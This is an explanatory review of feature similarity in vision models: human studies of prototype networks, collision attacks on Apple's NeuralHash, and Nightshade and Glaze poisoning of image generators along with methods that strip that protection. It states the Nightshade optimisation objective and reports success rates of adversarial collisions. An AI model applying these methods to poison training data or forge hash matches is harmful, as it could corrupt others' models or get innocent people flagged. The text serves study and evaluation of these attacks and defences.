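*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation on 950 participants. When participants saw ProtoPNet's explanation for one prediction, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. When they saw explanations for four species side by side, they picked the correct species 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations therefore helped participants somewhat, but not enough for them to catch most errors.

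Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was only 0.06. The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker. Its correlations were −0.25 and −0.52. Kim and colleagues treat negative values as agreement, presumably because they ranked the best match first. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but the p-values are consistent with only ten data points, which is too few to detect a moderate relationship.

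Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked workers directly whether prototypes looked similar to their matches in new photographs. Workers saw two prototype-match pairs at a time and could mark either pair, both or neither as similar. The researchers outlined the exact area of strong activation because ProtoPNet's rectangles sometimes included part of the bird when the real match was in the background. Workers judged 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches similar, and the rates for all six prototype networks in the study were between 32% and 43%.

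Yet the same study found that people could predict ProtoPNet's decision from its ten strongest matches 96.0% of the time. The display gave the species number and relative confidence for each match, so participants could get the answer by adding up the confidences for each species, without judging the pictures. People can apparently predict the network's decision even when they reject the comparisons it is based on.

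Better vision models won't necessarily close this gap. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found no correlation across six large models between ImageNet accuracy and how interpretable people found the features. Interpretability did correlate with agreement on broad similarities of meaning, and much less with agreement on fine visual detail. However, six models is a small sample for estimating correlations.

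### Newer designs

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, still describes the difference between human and computed similarity as unresolved. One difficulty is that a single score doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture produced the match. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture. ProtoConcepts shows several patches for each prototype so that viewers can look for what the patches have in common. PIP-Net's training encourages two altered copies of the same image to activate the same prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) involves the user and splits prototypes that mix several concepts.

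A different approach, like that of *LipSim*, limits how far a small pixel change can move the features. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, use prototypes for whole images and assign each image to the class of the nearest one. Let d₁ be the distance from an image's features to that prototype, and d₂ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If the features move by r, d₁ grows by at most r and d₂ shrinks by at most r, so the answer can't change while

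r < (d₂ − d₁)/2

This guarantee holds only in feature space. If the network also satisfies ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ near the image, a pixel change smaller than (d₂ − d₁)/(2L) can't change the answer. Khan and colleagues encourage this bound by adding random noise to training images and penalising features that move too far. On MNIST, their network was 52.9% accurate under PGD with changes of 0.20, while networks trained without the constraint failed almost completely. Training checks the bound only on random samples, so it doesn't guarantee that the bound holds everywhere near an image.

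The constraint also sets only an upper limit on the distance between two images' features. A network that gives every image the same features satisfies it with L = 0, but would treat any two images as identical. Limiting L can stop a head prototype's match from moving to the stomach after a tiny change to the image, but it can't ensure that the features of a headlight and a bird's eye are far apart.

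Researchers also differ in how they check whether matches look right. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports matches that are 17.06% more similar on average than those of the best competing design, as measured by LPIPS and DISTS. Both measures also compare deep features, so they may miss some of the mismatches they are supposed to detect. *DisParQ* (2026) instead tested 120 people, who saw examples of a learned concept and had to pick which of four regions in a new image the network would match to it. This is a stricter test than asking whether a match looks convincing, because participants must answer before they know what the network chose.

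### Showing the nearest training images

The same problem affects any explanation that displays the training images nearest to a new one in feature space. Such a display can correctly show which images the network treats as similar without showing why. The images differ or match in colour, shape, background and compression, and the distance may depend on only one of these. The viewer has to guess which, and will usually pick the one most noticeable to people.

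ProtoPNet computes its answer from similarity to prototypes, but an ordinary linear classifier does not use an image's neighbours in feature space. A very near neighbour is still informative, because its class scores must be nearly the same as the image's. But the nearest neighbour may be farther away and have little to do with the decision. The choice of neighbour can also be unstable, as Shifman and Weiss found when they shifted images by one pixel.

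To find out why two images match, someone has to change one property and measure the distance again. Elhadri and colleagues suggest, for example, changing a picture's colour to see whether the prototype still responds. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds explanations of this kind to ProtoPNet's prototypes. The method can test only the properties someone thinks to change. Hoffmann and colleagues could tell that compression mattered because they had added it themselves and had a clean copy of every photograph.

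## Feature matching in use: Apple's NeuralHash and the Nightshade tool

Prototype networks compare features to explain a decision. Apple planned to compare features on people's phones to recognise known images of child sexual abuse. Artists have since begun to use feature matching to alter their own pictures, so that companies get misleading data if they train image generators on the pictures without permission.

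### From 128 features to 96 bits

Comparing files is a poor way to find copies of a known image, because resizing a picture or changing its colours produces a different file. According to TidBITS's *FAQ about Apple's Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), the advantage of NeuralHash is that it can still match such copies. NeuralHash is a convolutional network whose features Apple reduces to a short binary code, called a *perceptual hash*. Similar pictures should have similar perceptual hashes, whereas cryptographic hash functions give completely different codes to files that differ only slightly.

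Apple announced the detection system in *Expanded Protections for Children* in August 2021, together with new parental controls for messages. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage, the phone would compute the photo's code and compare it with an encrypted list of codes for known illegal images. Child protection organisations would supply the list.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, studied the network after extracting it from a Mac. It takes an image of 360 by 360 pixels and produces a feature vector f(x) of 128 numbers. Apple trained it contrastively, so that altered copies of a picture should have feature vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. A fixed matrix with 96 rows then turns the features into a code:

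bit i = 1 if bᵢ · f(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise

Each row bᵢ defines a flat boundary through the origin of feature space, and bit i depends only on which side of that boundary the feature vector lies. If the boundaries have random directions, each one separates two feature vectors that are θ degrees apart with probability θ/180. The table assumes random directions.

| Angle between two feature vectors | Average number of bits that differ | Chance that all 96 bits agree |
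|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1° | 0.5 | 59% |
| 5° | 2.7 | 7% |
| 90° | 48 | 1 in 8 × 10²⁸ |

Two unrelated photographs should almost never share a code by accident, but an altered copy reliably keeps the original's code only if its feature vector rotates by much less than a degree.

To create a deliberate collision, an attacker only needs an image whose feature vector falls on the right side of 96 boundaries, as set by the chosen code. The Toronto attack had to match a particular feature vector, and far fewer images do that than match a given code.

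### Equal codes for unlike images, and the reverse

Developers found the first collision within two weeks of Apple's announcement. Hacker News' *Convert Apple NeuralHash model for CSAM Detection to ONNX* (2021), a discussion of how to extract the network, linked to one by 18 August. It also quotes a warning that codes can differ by a few bits between devices because their hardware rounds calculations differently. Such small errors matter partly because, with 96 random boundaries in 128 dimensions, a typical feature vector is only about 0.07 degrees from the nearest boundary.

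Struppek and colleagues then measured how often they could produce collisions. In place of the list of illegal images, they used the codes of 20,580 photographs of dogs. They altered 10,000 ImageNet photographs, trying to give each one the listed code closest to its own, and 90.8% ended up with exactly that code. Most of the altered photographs contained patches of colour, sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. In one example, a photograph of a protest march had the same code as an unrelated picture. The researchers warned that someone could get innocent people flagged by sending them such images, or that a government could use the images to identify its critics.

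Struppek and colleagues also found the opposite failure, in which two images look the same but have different codes. Hardly visible alterations changed at least one bit of the code for all 10,000 photographs. Tolerating a few mismatched bits wouldn't have solved the problem, because larger but still modest alterations changed more than half of the bits for every photograph.

The average L2 change was about 29 times as large for a collision as for changing a single bit, though this comparison is rough because the two searches weighted image quality differently. A larger change makes sense geometrically, because a collision requires the features to cross every boundary where the image's code differs from the chosen code, without crossing any others, while changing the code only requires them to cross the nearest boundary.

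Ordinary edits could change the code too. Across the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs, moderate compression changed about 2% of the 96 bits, while some other common edits changed more than a third. Struppek and colleagues suspect that Apple trained the network mostly on colour changes, which would have left it less prepared for other edits.

The codes also contain some information about what the pictures show. A classifier given only the 96 bits predicted the correct ImageNet class 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. That is too unreliable to classify a single photograph, but a large set of codes from one person could indicate what kinds of pictures that person keeps.

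### Apple's reply and the end of the plan

Apple replied that the extracted network was a generic version, not the final one, and pointed to further safeguards. An account would need about 30 matches before Apple could examine any of the matching images. Apple's servers would then check those images with a second, private hash, and a person would review them before Apple reported anyone.

These safeguards address the collisions well. An image made to match a code in the public network would probably not match in a second network the attacker had never seen, and a human reviewer would recognise a protest march. The safeguards don't help when a photograph's code has changed, because the photograph never reaches the second check. Struppek and colleagues add that the company must be able to read images to check them on a server, which puts the promised privacy in question.

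Much of the public criticism was about privacy rather than the network's accuracy. Galaxus' *NeuralHash update* quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, insisting that Apple was looking for illegal images stored in iCloud and not on iPhones, but adds that the comparison would take place on the phone. Critics also feared that governments would press Apple to add other kinds of images to the list, and no change to the network's features could have prevented that.

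Apple never put the system into use. The blog post *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection* notes that Apple had postponed it by 4 September 2021, and Apple confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan. In 2023 Apple said that scanning people's private photographs would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to wider surveillance, so the collisions were at most part of the reason for dropping it. Perceptual hashing continued without NeuralHash, since companies were already widely using Microsoft's PhotoDNA to find known images.

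### How Nightshade changes what a generator learns

Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from the University of Chicago, attack image generators, not classifiers. A generator such as Stable Diffusion learns from captioned pictures. An encoder compresses each picture into a smaller set of numbers, which serve as its features. A second network learns to produce such features from noise, guided by the caption, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. If a picture captioned "a dog" has the features of a cat, training on it teaches the generator to draw cats when someone asks for dogs.

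This is clean-label poisoning, as in Poison Frogs, but with a caption instead of a class label. The encoder normally stays fixed while the second network trains, so training can't undo the collision by moving the dog's features back. Training did undo such collisions when Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer of a classifier.

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that is meant to stop people from using generators to imitate a living artist's style. An imitator can fine-tune a generator by training it a little further on a few of the artist's pictures. Glaze alters the pictures before the artist publishes them, so that the encoder gives them features typical of another style. For example, a realistic charcoal portrait might have the features of an abstract painting. The tool is designed for cases where most or all of the pictures the imitator uses are protected.

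Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, aimed at the original generator instead, so that its output would change for everyone. To make "dog" produce cats, the method first selects captions that are strongly about dogs, each with its own photograph. It then asks a public generator for "a photo of a cat" many times and pairs each dog photograph x with one of these cat pictures, a. Finally, it looks for the change δ that solves

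minimise ‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖₂² + α · max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − 0.07, 0)

where F is the generator's encoder and α sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. The first term is the Toronto objective again. The second limits the visible change, measured with LPIPS instead of a pixel norm, although a small LPIPS distance can hide a large visible change, as Kettunen and colleagues showed. On Glaze's website, its developers acknowledge that their changes are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

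Two things reduce the number of poisoned pictures an attacker needs. First, no single concept has much training data. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, only about 0.1% had captions containing "dog", and more than 92% of concepts each appeared in less than 0.04%. Second, the poisoned pictures all push the generator in the same direction, toward very typical cats, whereas ordinary dog photographs vary in composition and caption, so their effects on the weights partly cancel.

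### How many pictures it took

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four image generators. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned images. The other three, including Stable Diffusion XL, were models that companies had already trained, and they trained these further on 100,000 images plus the poisoned images. They attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles). For each concept, they generated 1,000 pictures and counted the attack as successful on a picture if CLIP assigned it to a different concept. They also asked 185 people to rate how well pictures matched their prompts.

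The attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures and more than 84% of the time with 200. Clean generators failed the same test less than 8% of the time. A cruder attack, which gave pictures of cats captions about dogs, needed about 1,000 pictures to succeed 90% of the time.

Poisoning one concept also damaged related ones. The table gives success rates for Stable Diffusion XL, with concepts grouped by how far their names are from the poisoned concept in a text encoder's feature space.

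| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | 100 poisons | 200 poisons | 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

(Other tests in the paper give 91% instead of 96% for 200 poisons.) Poisoning "dog" also affected "puppy" and "husky", so a user couldn't avoid the problem by choosing a related word. Longer prompts didn't help either, as the success rate was still about 90% for prompts such as "a dog in the Amazon rainforest".

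A small number of poisons is enough because the update is small. If "dog" appears in 0.1% of captions, 100,000 images include only about 100 dogs, so 100 poisons equal the number of ordinary dog pictures in the update. In tests on the generator trained from scratch, the number of poisons needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean images related to the concept as that number grew. The three companies' generators were originally trained on an average of 986,000 related images per concept. If the 2% ratio held at that scale, poisoning the original training would take nearly 20,000 pictures for each concept.

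When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 pictures each, the generator produced poor pictures even for prompts they had not attacked. Its score for matching pictures to prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, below the 0.26 of a generator from 2017. This result also needs careful interpretation, because the 25,000 poisoned pictures would make up a fifth of the images in the update if they were added to 100,000 clean ones.

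In the main tests, the attacker also had the clean version of the victim's own generator. When the attacker used a different generator, attacks with 200 poisons succeeded between 72% and 90% of the time. Feature collisions transferred far less well between image classifiers, but the tests aren't directly comparable because Nightshade changes the response to a whole concept and uses many more poisons.

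The altered features didn't fully transfer to the models used to filter training data, which helped the attacker. Companies often use a model such as CLIP to discard images that don't match their captions. At a setting that wrongly rejected 10% of clean images, this filter caught only 47% of the poisons, because the altered dogs still had roughly the features of dogs in the filter's network. Shan and colleagues suggest that the generator's encoder and the alignment model learn different things, since the encoder has to preserve fine detail and the alignment model can concentrate on the general content. Replacing all captions with automatic ones didn't work either, because the captioning program usually recognised the dog and wrote "dog", the caption the attack needs.

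### Removing the protection

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) questioned whether changes like these can protect artists at all. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, they tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not Nightshade. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, after trying to remove the protection with standard image-processing tools. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared these imitations with imitations based on unprotected pictures, choosing the better one for quality and for style. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which workers chose the imitation based on protected pictures, so 50% means that the protection made no difference, and a score near 0% means that it worked.

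The most effective method added random noise to each picture and then used an upscaling program to restore it. Its median score was above 40% for all three tools. Imitations from Glaze-protected pictures scored 30% even with no attempt to remove the protection, while Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. The main difference was that Hönig and colleagues used another common fine-tuning program, and an artist can't control which program an imitator chooses.

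Hönig and colleagues also reported that an imitator who tried four methods and kept the best result for each picture did better than one working from unprotected art. That comparison favors the first imitator, because the second had only one attempt per picture. The judges weren't artists; most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. But an artist could still lose work if customers can't tell an imitation from the original.

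More broadly, they argue that an artist has to protect a picture before publishing it, while an imitator can save a copy and wait for a better removal method. A new version of the tool protects new pictures but not the copies that others have already saved.

The Glaze team reproduced part of the result, agreeing that the upscaling method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They then released version 2.1, which was more resistant. They also argued that the method often removes details of the original art along with the protection, especially in faces and textured pictures. In an update, they acknowledged that Hönig and colleagues' program produced better images than the one the Glaze team had first written for its tests.

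They disagreed mainly about the implications. The team pointed out that spam filters and virus scanners also fail sometimes, and people still benefit from them. Artists know they will have to update their protection. This is a reasonable defence of using the tools, but it doesn't address the problem of saved copies. According to Glaze's own description, the tool is not a permanent solution, and future methods could expose pictures that are protected today.

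In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) extended the challenge to Nightshade. Because anyone can download the protection tools, the researchers could produce as many protected pictures as they needed and train a network to recognise what the tools add. LightShed identified 99.98% of pictures altered by Nightshade, with no false alarms on clean ones. It then estimated the added pattern and subtracted it from the picture. One network could handle several protection tools, including Glaze.

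*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) helps explain why this works. The patterns that Glaze and Nightshade add are regular and closely follow each picture's content. In a detection network's feature space, protected pictures stayed grouped by content, with smaller differences that depended on the tool. Applying both tools to the same picture made the protection easier to detect. These findings are consistent with the claim that a generator's encoder represents the same picture very differently, because the detector has its own feature space and was trained to detect the alterations.

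LightShed also weakens a fallback argument for Nightshade. Shan and colleagues had argued that Nightshade would still help artists if companies detected the poisoned pictures, because a company that filtered them out would no longer be training on them. A company that can clean the pictures can train on them anyway. Nightshade's developers had never promised lasting protection. They described the tool on their website, as quoted by The American Genius, as "unlikely to stay future proof over long periods of time".

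Removing the protection no longer requires a specialised tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can defeat it, and warns that these models will improve. Glaze's developers have continued to release new versions. The project's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, lists version 2.2 as the latest, but the improvement it announces is support for newer graphics cards.

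### Evidence from commercial generators

Artists have adopted the tools. Shan and colleagues counted 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days, and the University of Cambridge puts total downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million. Download counts don't show how many altered pictures people published or whether any company trained on them.

No company or independent researcher has publicly confirmed that Nightshade damaged a commercial image generator. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that companies filter and clean their data before training, which makes commercial systems much harder to poison than a laboratory model. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no damage has occurred, because outsiders seldom know what a commercial generator was trained on, and a company that found poisoned pictures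 would have little reason to announce it. Nightshade could also act as a deterrent, if fear of poisoning leads companies to avoid artists' pictures or pay for licensed ones. Shan and colleagues give this as one of the tool's purposes, but download figures can't show whether it has worked.
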